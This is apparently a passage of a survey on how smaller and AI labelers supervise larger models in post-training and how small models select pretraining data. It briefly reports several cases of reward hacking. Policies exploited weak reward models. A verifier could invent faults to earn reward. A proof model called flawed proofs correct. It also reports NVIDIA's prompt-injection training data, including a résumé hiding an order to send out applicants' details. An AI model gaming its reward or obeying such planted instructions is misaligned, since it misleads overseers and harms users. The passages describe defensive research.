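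The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. Performance on held-out data rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report gives its PGR as 0.78, well below the best.

The method treats the teacher's label and the strong model's initial opinion as two pieces of evidence and combines them by Bayes' rule:

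odds that A is better = strong model's odds for A × reliability of the teacher's label

Suppose the teacher picks reply A and is right 70% of the time, so its label multiplies the odds for A by 0.7/0.3. If the strong model initially gives A a 10% chance, the combined probability is about 21%, and the method rejects the teacher's label. If the strong model gives A a 48% chance, the combined probability is 68%, and the method keeps the label. The full method estimates the teacher's reliability separately for each example, then repeats the calculation with the trained student's predictions.

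According to Wen and colleagues, the Sonnet 4 base model's predictions on the production data were too close to 50/50 for the method to correct many labels. They suspect this was because of how they prompted the model. They had it choose A or B in a single token, and did not try letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigned to each full reply.

This trial shows that a high PGR on a pair of small models is not enough to predict an improvement in production. It also fits the researchers' observation that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets. The trial did not use the method with a PGR of 0.97, so it is not evidence that that method would fail on Sonnet 4. It covered only one method, one dataset and one way of extracting the model's judgments, so it also does not rule out weak-to-strong training for large models in general.

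## How do AI companies use smaller and AI labelers in post-training?

AI companies now use models for much of the labeling in post-training, but few of the cases they describe publicly are weak-to-strong, where a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The labeler is usually at least as capable as the model being trained, or it has a narrow task that a small model can do well. Programs that check answers provide much of the remaining supervision, including on hard problems.

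Most of what outsiders know comes from companies that release their models' parameters, since these companies also tend to publish technical reports. The reports seldom include controlled comparisons, such as against the same model trained on human labels, so they are better evidence of what developers do than of how much each step helps.

### Nemotron-4 340B

The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a language model with 340 billion parameters. Over 98% of the model's post-training data was synthetic (written by models). NVIDIA said that Burns and colleagues' work on weak-to-strong generalization inspired how it made the data.

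NVIDIA started with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a model with about 47 billion parameters from the French company Mistral. It used Mixtral to generate broad topics, then subtopics, then questions about each one. The questions were too short, so NVIDIA had Mixtral make them more specific. A model then turned the questions into three-turn conversations by writing both the user's and the assistant's messages.

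While Nemotron was still being pretrained, NVIDIA took a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) and trained it on data generated by Mixtral. The resulting model did better than Mixtral, so NVIDIA used it to generate the next round of data and trained a later checkpoint on that. The second round of data was better than the first, and the base model had also improved by then.

NVIDIA defines "weak" and "strong" by benchmark scores, not size, and in the second round the teacher and the student were the same size. Even in the first round, it is hard to know how much the weak teacher contributed. The 340B checkpoint was already better than Mixtral's base model before any post-training. NVIDIA didn't report how well the same checkpoint would have done with better labels, so there is no ceiling for calculating a PGR. As the OLMo2 results in the previous section showed, a strong student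 can beat a weak teacher without learning much from it.

People also contributed more than the 98% figure suggests. NVIDIA counted about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half for supervised fine-tuning and half for reward-model and preference training. Supervised fine-tuning used about 800,000 coding examples and 200,000 others, and the largest preference dataset had 300,000 pairs. The human examples are therefore about 1.5% of the total, which fits NVIDIA's claim, but their share would be closer to 4% without the coding examples. NVIDIA's count also seems to leave out public datasets it added, some of which, such as PRM800K, contain human labels.

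The 10,000 examples used to train the reward model had an especially large influence because the model's ratings were used to select a large amount of synthetic data. People had rated the replies in each example for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA trained a 340B reward model to predict these ratings, then used a weighted sum of its predictions to filter conversations and rank replies for preference training. In early rounds, NVIDIA had instead prompted a language model to pick the better reply. On a benchmark's hard chat comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time, the prompted model was right 54% of the time and the reward model 87%.

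NVIDIA also changed how the student learned from these rankings. DPO uses only the order of two replies, so it pushes them apart even when one is barely better. NVIDIA's alternative, reward-aware preference optimization, aims for a gap that matches the reward model's:

β × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))] ≈ η × [r(A) − r(B)]

Here π(A) is the probability that the policy writes reply A, π₀(A) is the same probability before this stage of training, r is the reward model's score, and β and η are constants. The left side measures how far training has shifted the policy towards A and away from B. If A scores 4.0 and B scores 3.9, the policy should shift only slightly. Mistakes on close pairs therefore do less harm, and Tao and Li found that a weak labeler makes most of its mistakes on such pairs. After the first round with this method, the model followed every instruction in 78.2% of test prompts,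 up from 61.7% after DPO. NVIDIA also used a larger dataset with looser filtering, so the method may not account for all of the improvement.

### Small reward models for large policies

Using a small evaluator for a large policy is older than research on weak-to-strong generalization. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They trained policies with up to 175 billion parameters but used a reward model with only 6 billion, because this saved a lot of compute and they had found that training a 175B reward model could be unstable.

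InstructGPT's reward model was a small-model labeler. It learned from people's rankings of replies and applied their preferences to many more replies. Those people were competent to supervise it because they could read and judge the replies they ranked.

More recently, Shopee, an online shopping company based in Singapore, used an 8B reward model to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters (*Each Prompt Matters*, 2025). When a reference answer was available, the reward model gave the larger model's answer a reward of 1 if it was at least as good as the reference and 0 if it was worse. A small model can make this comparison more easily than it can judge a difficult answer without a reference.

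NVIDIA had more trouble with small reward models when it trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when the reward model was smaller or less capable. Reward models that reason before scoring helped, but many failures remained. NVIDIA then built a reward model from Ultra itself and trained it on more data.

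This large training run is direct evidence against the hope that a small evaluator can safely train a much stronger policy. However, it is an observation from practice, not an experiment comparing several sizes of reward model. NVIDIA also increased the reward model's size and the data together, so either change could have helped.

An evaluator as large as the policy can also fail. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a 4B policy trained with a 4B reasoning judge reached a peak rating of 803 from a separate evaluator, then fell to 501 as training continued. Training the judge had produced a better policy at first, but by then a policy trained with an untrained version of the same judge was slightly ahead, at 542.

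*QUBRIC* (2026) reports a more favourable result for smaller judges. It uses rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria for a good answer to a question. With the questions, rubrics and policy held fixed, a 32B judge produced results competitive with those from a 235B judge and a leading commercial model. *QUBRIC* suggests this is because a judge mainly has to apply each criterion reliably, which doesn't require the most capable model. The 235B judge had the slight advantage of less often passing or failing every answer in a group. Under GRPO, a policy learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward.

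The two findings are compatible. NVIDIA's problem arose in general chat, where the evaluator has to judge which of two replies is better, whereas with a rubric, part of that judgment is already made. In the same project, NVIDIA also used a smaller model for narrow checks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with about 120 billion parameters, compared them with reference answers. NVIDIA kept the 545,431 solutions that gpt-oss-120b judged correct.

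The same 120B model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote solutions to programming problems for Ultra, including 1.2 million in Python and 1 million in C++, and NVIDIA filtered them before training. Ultra is more than four times as large, but gpt-oss-120b was probably the better programmer at that stage, because it had already learned to reason at length and Ultra was a base model with no post-training.

NVIDIA also used two of its smaller models to make safety data for Ultra. The data covers prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a document that an AI agent reads during another task. For example, a résumé might contain an order to send the applicants' details to an outside address. Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), rewrote each hidden instruction until the 30B Nemotron 3 Nano followed it. NVIDIA kept only the attacks that worked,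 then trained a version of Ultra to resist them, using a program to check whether it had carried out the hidden instruction. Attacks that work on a 30B model may be cruder than those a 550B model will face in use, so this method may depend on some easy-to-hard generalization.

### Models that judge their own kind

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model supervise a model of similar capability. The first stage used written principles, such as preferring the less harmful reply. The model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using one of these principles and rewrote it. Anthropic then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers.

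In the second stage, a language model read pairs of replies and chose the one that better followed a principle. Its choices trained a reward model, which guided reinforcement learning. People wrote the principles and labeled replies for helpfulness, but the model provided the harmlessness labels. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and *Large Language Models Post-training* (2025), a survey of the field, treats it as a standard alternative to RLHF.

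In Constitutional AI, a capable model judges answers using a set of principles, much as it would use a rubric. Like easy-to-hard methods, this relies on judging being easier than answering. But the labeler isn't trained on easy problems and then used on harder ones, and the student doesn't have to surpass a weaker teacher.

Later developers combined this kind of judgement with verifiable rewards. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. During reinforcement learning, programs checked the model's answers where they could, and on other tasks the model judged its own outputs against rubrics.

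### From human marks to automatic ones in DeepSeekMath-V2

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public account of a developer replacing human labels on difficult work. They wanted to train a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Checking final answers wouldn't work, because a proof often has no final answer and bad reasoning can lead to a right answer.

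They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had a DeepSeek model attempt them. Mathematical experts marked a sample of the attempts with 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The researchers then trained an evaluator, which they call a verifier, to list a proof's faults and give it a mark. Its reward depended on how close that mark was to the expert's:

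score reward = 1 − |verifier's mark − expert's mark|

Under this reward, a verifier could give a bad proof the right mark, invent the faults it listed, and still get the full reward. Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's written analyses, and used those grades to train a second evaluator, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults exist and justify the mark. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that inventing faults lowered the reward. The average quality of the analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's marks stayed equally accurate.

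The model that writes proofs started from the verifier's parameters, so the labeler and the policy were the same size. The underlying V3.2 base model has 671 billion parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). When Shao and colleagues asked an early version to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore weighted proof quality at 0.76 and self-assessment quality at 0.24 in the reward. With this weighting, a flawed proof earns more reward if the model reports the flaw than if it calls the proof correct.

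As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. The researchers replaced the experts with a procedure that uses more compute:

1. The verifier analyses the same proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority vote decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest mark are valid, the proof gets that mark.
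4. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof gets full marks.
5. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

Repetition helps because a single reading can easily miss a subtle mistake. If the verifier has a 20% chance of catching a particular error, 16 independent readings have a 97% chance of catching it at least once. Confirming a reported error is also easier than finding one. For example, if the reported error is that a proof divides by x − y without ruling out x = y, the meta-verifier only has to look at that line and judge whether the objection matters.

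In the last two rounds of training, this procedure supplied all the labels. In quality checks, the labels agreed well with experts' judgements. But repeated readings by the same model are not fully independent. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, a proof with only that kind of error would get full marks however many times the verifier read it.

Experts graded the final model's best competition proofs, so the main results don't depend on the verifier's scores. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. For these results, the model started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses per problem, before it began revising.

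### Larger models teaching smaller ones

Developers describe distillation, in which a stronger model trains a weaker one, far more often than the reverse, weak-to-strong training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that the Chinese company Alibaba put its two main models, with 235 billion and 32 billion parameters, through four stages of post-training. The smaller Qwen3 models learned from those two instead, which took about a tenth of the computing time. This method produces good small models with less computing, but the developer needs a stronger model first.

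NVIDIA used larger models as teachers for Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists demonstrations from gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and a 480B Qwen coding model. For the reward model, NVIDIA trained Alibaba's 235B model to match people's ratings of replies. NVIDIA's later *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same 235B model for this purpose.

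The evaluator was eight times the size of the policy and took a lot of compute to run, so NVIDIA reduced the number of comparisons. The policy generated 16 replies to each prompt, and comparing every pair would have taken 120 comparisons. NVIDIA arranged the replies in a circle and compared each with the next, which took only 16. Each reply was shown first once and second once, which helps because judges can favour whichever reply comes first.

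Models trained on the outputs of large teachers learn the teachers' faults as well as their skills. NVIDIA audited Nano's synthetic data and found that some teachers occasionally wrote reasoning that sided with particular political entities or promoted nationalist narratives. It removed examples containing phrases such as "our nation" or "our party". A keyword filter misses slant expressed in other words, so subtler examples could have remained.

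In 2026, developers began to use a form of distillation in which a model learns from specialised copies of itself. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialists for Ultra, in areas such as software engineering, web search and office work. It then had the main model write its own answers while the specialist for that area scored each token:

score of a token = log(specialist's probability) − log(student's probability)

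If the specialist assigns a token probability 0.6 and the student assigns it 0.2, the score is positive, and training makes the student more likely to write that token. This method scores every token instead of giving the whole answer a single score, as an ordinary verifiable reward does.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports how much of the gap between student and specialist this closed, calculated the same way as SGR. On Terminal Bench, a set of tasks at a computer's command line, the student's score rose from 44.5% to 54.0%, above its specialist's 50.0%. NVIDIA attributes part of this gain to skills from the other specialists. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, the student's score rose only from 25.6% to 26.7%, though its specialist scored 32.1%.

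NVIDIA attributes the difference to the reasoning specialist having trained on DeepSeek-V4-Pro solutions that the student had never seen. A specialist can only score what the student writes, and the student rarely wrote anything like those solutions. This fits the view that, in weak-to-strong generalization, supervision mostly selects among abilities a model already has.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a similar method for two models, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained specialists by reinforcement learning and distilled them into one model. This replaced an earlier stage of training on every kind of task together. According to a commentary, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot did much the same with its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, using nine specialists, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort. None of these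 developers described a weaker model supervising a stronger one at this stage.

### Programs that check hard problems

Models have improved a great deal on hard mathematics and programming, but verifiable rewards explain this more simply than easy-to-hard generalization does. A program can check the answer to a hard problem with as little compute as the answer to an easy one, so developers can train on hard problems directly.

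Developers can apply this to many kinds of tasks. Nemotron 3 Nano's reinforcement learning included about 121,000 mathematics problems with known answers and 22,000 programming problems with up to 50 tests each. It also included 690 office tasks, in which the model used 26 tools to do things like send emails and schedule meetings. A program then checked whether the resulting databases contained what they should.

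A person or model still has to produce the correct answers, but doesn't have to be better at the task than the policy. Competition organisers, for example, publish solutions to their own problems. NVIDIA based 135,000 science and engineering questions, and their answers, on reference documents. The person or model writing such a question can have more information than the policy without being more capable, because the passage they start from contains the answer.

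Formal proofs need even less from a labeler, because a computer can check them. NVIDIA had gpt-oss-120b translate 580,000 theorems from online mathematics communities into Lean, a language for writing such proofs, which gave 550,000 usable statements. A 32B model that specialises in proofs then made up to four attempts at each statement, with several rounds of correction. In total, 920,000 proofs passed Lean's check, and NVIDIA used 300,000 of them after further filtering. The translation is the weak point, since Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the statement means what the original author intended. NVIDIA checked the translations by having a model translate the statements back into ordinary language and comparing the meanings.

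Developers with such checks have good reason to avoid easy problems. NVIDIA removed every task that Nano solved on all its attempts, then moved gradually from tasks with high success rates to tasks with low ones. This easy-to-hard curriculum doesn't test easy-to-hard generalization, because the hard tasks came with correct rewards. For Ultra's specialist in competitive programming, NVIDIA dropped problems that an earlier version had solved in all eight attempts. Training on the remaining 3,500 raised the specialist's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, by 2.4 points.

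For Llama 4, Meta used Llama models to judge which fine-tuning examples were easy and removed more than half of the data, according to its blog post *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). For Behemoth, the largest model in the family, it removed 95%. These AI labelers rated the difficulty of examples, not their correctness. Meta reported that fine-tuning on too many easy examples could limit what the model learned in reinforcement learning.

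Policies can also exploit a program's checks. NVIDIA trained Ultra's software specialist to fix bugs in real projects and used hidden tests to determine the reward. The specialist could have looked up the official fix in the project's later history, so NVIDIA deleted that history from the specialist's copy and blocked commands that could download it again. With a learned evaluator, a developer also has to worry about flattering or misleading answers.

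### What closed developers leave out

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training method from its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. Developers of closed models have mostly done the same since. They publish benchmark scores and safety tests for new models, but generally not the number of parameters, the size of the reward model or the proportion of labels that came from people.

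Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a small model supervises a larger one in the training of current Claude, GPT or Gemini models. Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few public examples, found no clear benefit. Open reports are an imperfect substitute because the models they describe are usually somewhat less capable. *Kimi K3* (2026), for example, reports that the model trailed the best closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI at its release in July 2026.

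### Which cases are weak-to-strong or easy-to-hard?

The table sorts the main cases by the relative size of the labeler. Sizes are total parameters.

| Direction | Developer and year | Labeler | Model in training | What the labeler supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller to larger | OpenAI, 2022 | 6B reward model | InstructGPT, 175B | Scores for replies |
| Smaller to larger | NVIDIA, 2024 | Mixtral-8x7B, about 47B | First Nemotron-4 checkpoint, 340B | Prompts, conversations and preference data |
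| Smaller to larger | Shopee, 2025 | 8B reward model | Hundred-billion scale | Comparisons with reference answers |
| Smaller to larger | NVIDIA, 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550B | Code solutions and answer checks |
| Similar size | Anthropic, 2022 | Language model with written principles | Chat assistant | Choices of the less harmful reply |
| Similar size | NVIDIA, 2024 | Earlier Nemotron-4, 340B | Later Nemotron-4, 340B | Conversations and preference data |
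| Similar size | Moonshot AI, 2025 | Kimi K2, 1T | Kimi K2, 1T | Judgements against rubrics |
| Similar size | DeepSeek, 2025 | Proof verifier, 671B | Proof writer, 671B | Marks for proofs |
| Similar size | NVIDIA, 2026 | Reward model built from Ultra, 550B | Chat specialist for Ultra, 550B | Scores for replies |
| Larger to smaller | Alibaba, 2025 | Qwen3, 235B and 32B | Smaller Qwen3 models | Answers and token probabilities |
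| Larger to smaller | NVIDIA, 2025 | Reward model built from Qwen3, 235B | Nemotron 3 Nano, 30B | Scores for replies |
| Larger to smaller | NVIDIA, 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6T | Reasoning specialist for Ultra, 550B | Science and mathematics solutions |
| Program | NVIDIA, 2025 | Tests, known answers and database checks | Nemotron 3 Nano, 30B | Verifiable rewards |

Only the first round of Nemotron-4 is clearly weak-to-strong training, because the student learned from a less capable model's data and then outperformed that model. In later rounds, NVIDIA used a reward model that was as large as the student and had learned from human ratings, so the finished model also relied heavily on supervision that wasn't weak. The reward models at OpenAI and Shopee were much smaller than their policies, but OpenAI's applied human preferences and Shopee's could consult reference answers, so neither case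 shows that a small model's own judgement was enough.

DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closest to easy-to-hard generalization. Experts marked early proofs, and the verifier went on to mark later ones whose errors were harder to find. But Shao and colleagues also used repeated checks to produce new labels for the difficult proofs and retrained the verifier on them, so they didn't rely on generalization alone. The early problems were also already hard by ordinary standards, since they came from olympiads and similar contests.

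None of these developers describes training a large general-purpose model only on labels for easy problems and relying on it to handle hard ones. They trained on hard problems when they could check the answers, and otherwise mostly used an evaluator about as capable as the model being trained.

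## How do small models choose the data for larger ones?

Small models help choose pretraining data in three main ways. A small classifier can grade documents for quality, a small language model can rank them by how hard they are to predict, and small trial runs can determine how much text to take from each source. All three can reduce the compute needed to train a larger model, if choosing the data takes much less compute than training on it. The small model only has to pick text worth learning from, so these methods avoid much of the difficulty of weak-to-strong training.

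### Classifiers that grade web pages

Most pretraining text comes from the web, which is full of advertising, menus and gibberish. A capable language model can identify the pages worth keeping, but running it on every page is expensive. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that grading all of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million. Developers therefore have a large model grade a sample of pages, then train a small classifier to predict the grades of the rest.

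Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they made FineWeb-Edu this way:

1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt asked it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages.
2. A small existing model converted each page into a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts Llama's grade from those numbers.
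3. This classifier graded all 15 trillion tokens of a larger dataset, FineWeb, in 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips.
4. The researchers kept pages with a grade of at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

They then trained a 1.71B model on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. The model trained on filtered data scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, compared with 33% and 46% for the one trained on unfiltered data. With the filtered data, a model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next-best public dataset on that test, needed about 300 billion, roughly eight times as many. However, educational pages help most with exam questions like MMLU's, and the model trained on unfiltered FineWeb was better at predicting ordinary web text.

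Meta used the same approach for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used Llama 2 to judge whether sample documents met its quality requirements. It then trained DistilRoberta, a small text classifier, on those judgements and used it to score the rest. Similar classifiers found pages with code and mathematical reasoning. Meta's account of this filtering gives no figure for the compute it saved.

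The recipe is still in use in 2026. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a 2.7B German model whose developers had a 24B model grade sample pages, then trained a small classifier on the grades. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish model whose developers added another step. Their first good classifier handled only about 97 documents a second, so they trained a much simpler one on 480,000 of its decisions. The copy was about 90 times faster and agreed with the original 94.4% of the time. But the original had matched the large model's exact grades only 70.7% of the time, so high agreement between the two classifiers doesn't mean either is very accurate.

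Some of the errors are systematic. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) tested FineWeb-Edu's classifier on pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, which scored higher than the originals in all 26 subject areas. People then graded the pages whose scores had changed most, and on average gave them 0.77 points less than a 70B Llama model did. These were extreme cases, so the typical gap may be smaller, but the large model seems to have passed on some of its bias to the classifier.

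### Ranking documents by a small model's loss

The second method needs no grades. Researchers train a small reference model on a random sample of the data, then measure how badly it predicts each remaining document:

loss = −(1/T) × sum over the document's T tokens of log P(token | the tokens before it)

With logarithms to base 2, a document whose tokens each get a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1, and one whose tokens each get 1/16 has a loss of 4. Researchers often report perplexity, which is 2 raised to this loss and ranks documents in the same order. Repetitive text has a low loss. Text with a high loss may be informative or nonsense.

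Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, used a 125M reference model to choose data for 1B and 3B models. They tested this on the Pile, a dataset drawn mostly from curated sources, and Dolma, which is 81% web pages. Keeping the half with the highest loss worked best for the Pile, and keeping the middle half worked best for Dolma, perhaps because the least predictable web pages are often junk. In the table, a score of zero means the model did no better than guessing.

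| Data | Model | Average score with all data | Average score with selected half | Share of steps needed to match the first score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | 1B | 13.7 | 15.6 | 76% |
| Pile | 3B | 18.6 | 20.7 | 69% |
| Dolma | 1B | 13.8 | 15.4 | 78% |
| Dolma | 3B | 19.2 | 19.8 | 88% |

Models trained on the selected half scored lower on symbolic problem solving in all four comparisons, which the averages don't show. The benefit on Dolma also fell from 1.5 points to 0.8 when a 1B model trained for five times as long. This matters because developers often train small models for longer than is compute-optimal, as Meta did with the smaller Llama 3 models.

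Selection also reduces the supply of text. Ankner and colleagues found that training on the same selected data more than four times added very little. Four passes through FineWeb-Edu would provide about 5 trillion tokens, but the largest Llama 3 model trained on 15.6 trillion. A developer training at that scale has to filter less strictly or find more text.

A fixed ranking also ignores what the larger model has already learned. Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024), in *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*, used a score that changes during training:

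learnability = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

An example scores highly if the reference model predicts it well and the model in training doesn't yet. Pure noise scores low, because neither model can predict it. JEST uses this score to choose whole batches of captioned images.

JEST discarded 80% of candidate examples, which let a model trained on 1 billion examples match one trained on 3 billion without selection. But scoring the discarded candidates made each step take about four times as much compute, so the total would have been a third higher than without selection. Storing the reference model's scores reduced the compute per step to 2.3 times the baseline, so training took about 23% less compute overall. Evans and colleagues then scored images at low resolution, which cut the extra compute per step to 10%. This version matched a leading model with about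 a tenth of the compute.

That tenfold saving is weak evidence about small scorers for language models, because the task was matching images to text and the final version of JEST replaced the small scoring model of earlier work with a low-resolution pass through the model in training. JEST also relied on a reference model trained on carefully curated data. Graphcore Research's *Bad Students Make Great Teachers*, a summary of an earlier paper by Evans and others, describes a closer example. A scorer with 5.6 million parameters reduced the compute for training a 304-million-parameter image classifier by 25%. Previous methods of this kind had saved no compute once researchers counted the compute used for the reference model.

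### When scoring cancels the saving

Training on a token takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter, compared with about 2 for processing it. As a check, 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens comes to 3.8×10²⁵ FLOPs, which is the figure Meta gives for Llama 3. The relative cost of scoring is therefore

scoring cost / training cost = (2 × scorer's parameters × tokens scored) / (6 × model's parameters × tokens trained on)

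Suppose a developer scores 10 trillion tokens and trains a 100B model on the best 5 trillion, which costs 3×10²⁴ FLOPs.

| Scorer | FLOPs to score 10 trillion tokens | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 2.5×10²¹ | 0.08% |
| 1B | 2×10²² | 0.7% |
| 10B | 2×10²³ | 7% |
| 70B | 1.4×10²⁴ | 47% |

If training on the selected 5 trillion tokens works as well as training on 6.25 trillion unselected ones, selection saves 7.5×10²³ FLOPs of training. A scorer with about 37 billion parameters would use up that whole saving, and a 70B scorer would use nearly twice as much compute as it saved. This is why FineWeb-Edu's 70B model graded only a sample.

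Larger scorers choose somewhat better data. *When Less is More* (2023) compared scorers with 124 million to 52 billion parameters, and the final model's perplexity was 2.2% better with the largest than in the best result with the smallest. The largest also takes about 420 times as much compute to run, and would add 35% to the cost of training in the example above.

The formula leaves out the compute used to train the scorer, which can matter when the final model is small. By the same arithmetic, training and running Ankner and colleagues' reference model would take about 4% or 5% of the compute for a 3B run. That leaves most of the 31% saved on the Pile but uses up more than a third of the 12% saved on Dolma. For the 1B models, it would use up more than half of the saving on either dataset. Developing a filter can also take more compute than running it. Penedo and colleagues used about 80,000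 chip-hours for test models for FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, compared with 6,000 for the final grading. However, a dataset needs grading only once, and any number of models can then train on it.

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, tested this trade-off in fine-tuning, with more than 600 training runs on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Selecting data by perplexity justified the compute it used only when the model being trained was at least five times the size of the scorer. The ratio had to be at least ten for a method that estimates how a training step on each example would affect the target task. With a scorer as large as the final model, that method needs about as much compute to score an example as to train on it, so a developer could train on all the data instead. Under a fixed compute budget, methods that needed little compute, such as word matching, usually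 did better than either.

### Small trial runs that set the mixture

Developers also have to decide how much of the training text should come from each source, such as web pages, code or scientific papers. Training a full-sized model on each mixture would be far too expensive, so they test the mixtures on small "proxy" models. According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), the key approximation is to substitute a cheap proxy run for training the main model.

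Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, find a mixture with two small runs:

1. They train a 280M reference model on the existing mixture.
2. They train a second 280M model, the proxy, and regularly compare its loss on each source with the reference model's. Sources on which the proxy is furthest behind get more weight.
3. They average the weights over the proxy's whole run and train the large model on the resulting mixture.

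The weights change by the rule

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(proxy's loss − reference model's loss)

If two sources start with equal weights and the proxy's loss is higher than the reference model's by 0.5 on one and 0.1 on the other, the new weights are about 60% and 40%. On the Pile, DoReMi raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut the share of arXiv papers from 11% to 0.4%.

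An 8B model trained on the new mixture matched the baseline's accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The two small runs used 8% as much compute as the baseline run, so the total saving was a little over half. But the baseline used the Pile's default proportions, which its creators had chosen by rules of thumb. On another dataset, DoReMi's proportions only matched the ones Google had already tuned on test tasks. A developer who already has a good mixture would save much less compute. A 1B proxy led to worse results than the 280M one.

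Later methods search more efficiently. RegMix trains hundreds of tiny models on different mixtures and fits a formula that predicts the loss for untried ones. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also uses the losses recorded partway through each run, so the mixture can change as training proceeds. It beat RegMix with a quarter of the proxy compute, but was tested only with a 1B model and 25 billion tokens. *FastMix* (2026) reports cutting the search from hundreds of GPU-hours to nearly one. Meta used roughly 31 million GPU-hours for its 405B model, so at that scale even hundreds of hours are trivial, and finding the right mixture matters more than finding it quickly.

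It often may not. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, write that data teams at frontier companies routinely use proxy models, but found that a slight change in the learning rate could reverse which of two datasets looked better. The learning rate, η, sets the size of each training step. For one step, the change in test loss is roughly

change in loss ≈ −aη + bη²

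where a measures how closely the training data points the model in the right direction and b measures the effect of curvature. Suppose dataset A has a = 3 and b = 2, and dataset B has a = 2 and b = 0.5. With η = 0.1, the loss falls by 0.28 with A and about 0.20 with B. With η = 1, it falls by 1 with A and 1.5 with B, so the ranking flips.

Wang and colleagues recommend training proxies with a tiny learning rate, so that the first term dominates. With this change, a 125M model ranked 23 datasets almost exactly as a carefully tuned 1B model did, with a rank correlation above 0.95. They didn't test models larger than 1B. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that tiny proxies tend to be inaccurate for mathematics and code because they haven't trained enough. Many teams therefore use mid-sized proxies, which are more accurate but too expensive for many research institutes.

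For Llama 3, Meta used several small models to predict how a large one would perform on each data mixture, then trained a larger model on the most promising candidate as a check. In one case, though, a small model's result didn't transfer to the larger one. Adding the training problems from GSM8K and MATH near the end of pretraining improved an 8B model's scores on those benchmarks by 24.0% and 6.4%, but the gains for the 405B model were negligible.

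Locai Labs made Jupiter-N, a 120B model, by further post-training Nemotron 3 Super on Welsh, British culture and command-line work. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, first refined the data mixture on a 4B Nemotron model. Adding machine-translated Welsh conversations to the mixture raised the 4B model's score on a Welsh knowledge test from 29.25% to 37.5%, but its instruction-following score fell from 83.7% to 76.9%, so Drayson added more of Nemotron's original training data. The finished 120B model improved by 5.25 points on the Welsh test and slightly on instruction following.

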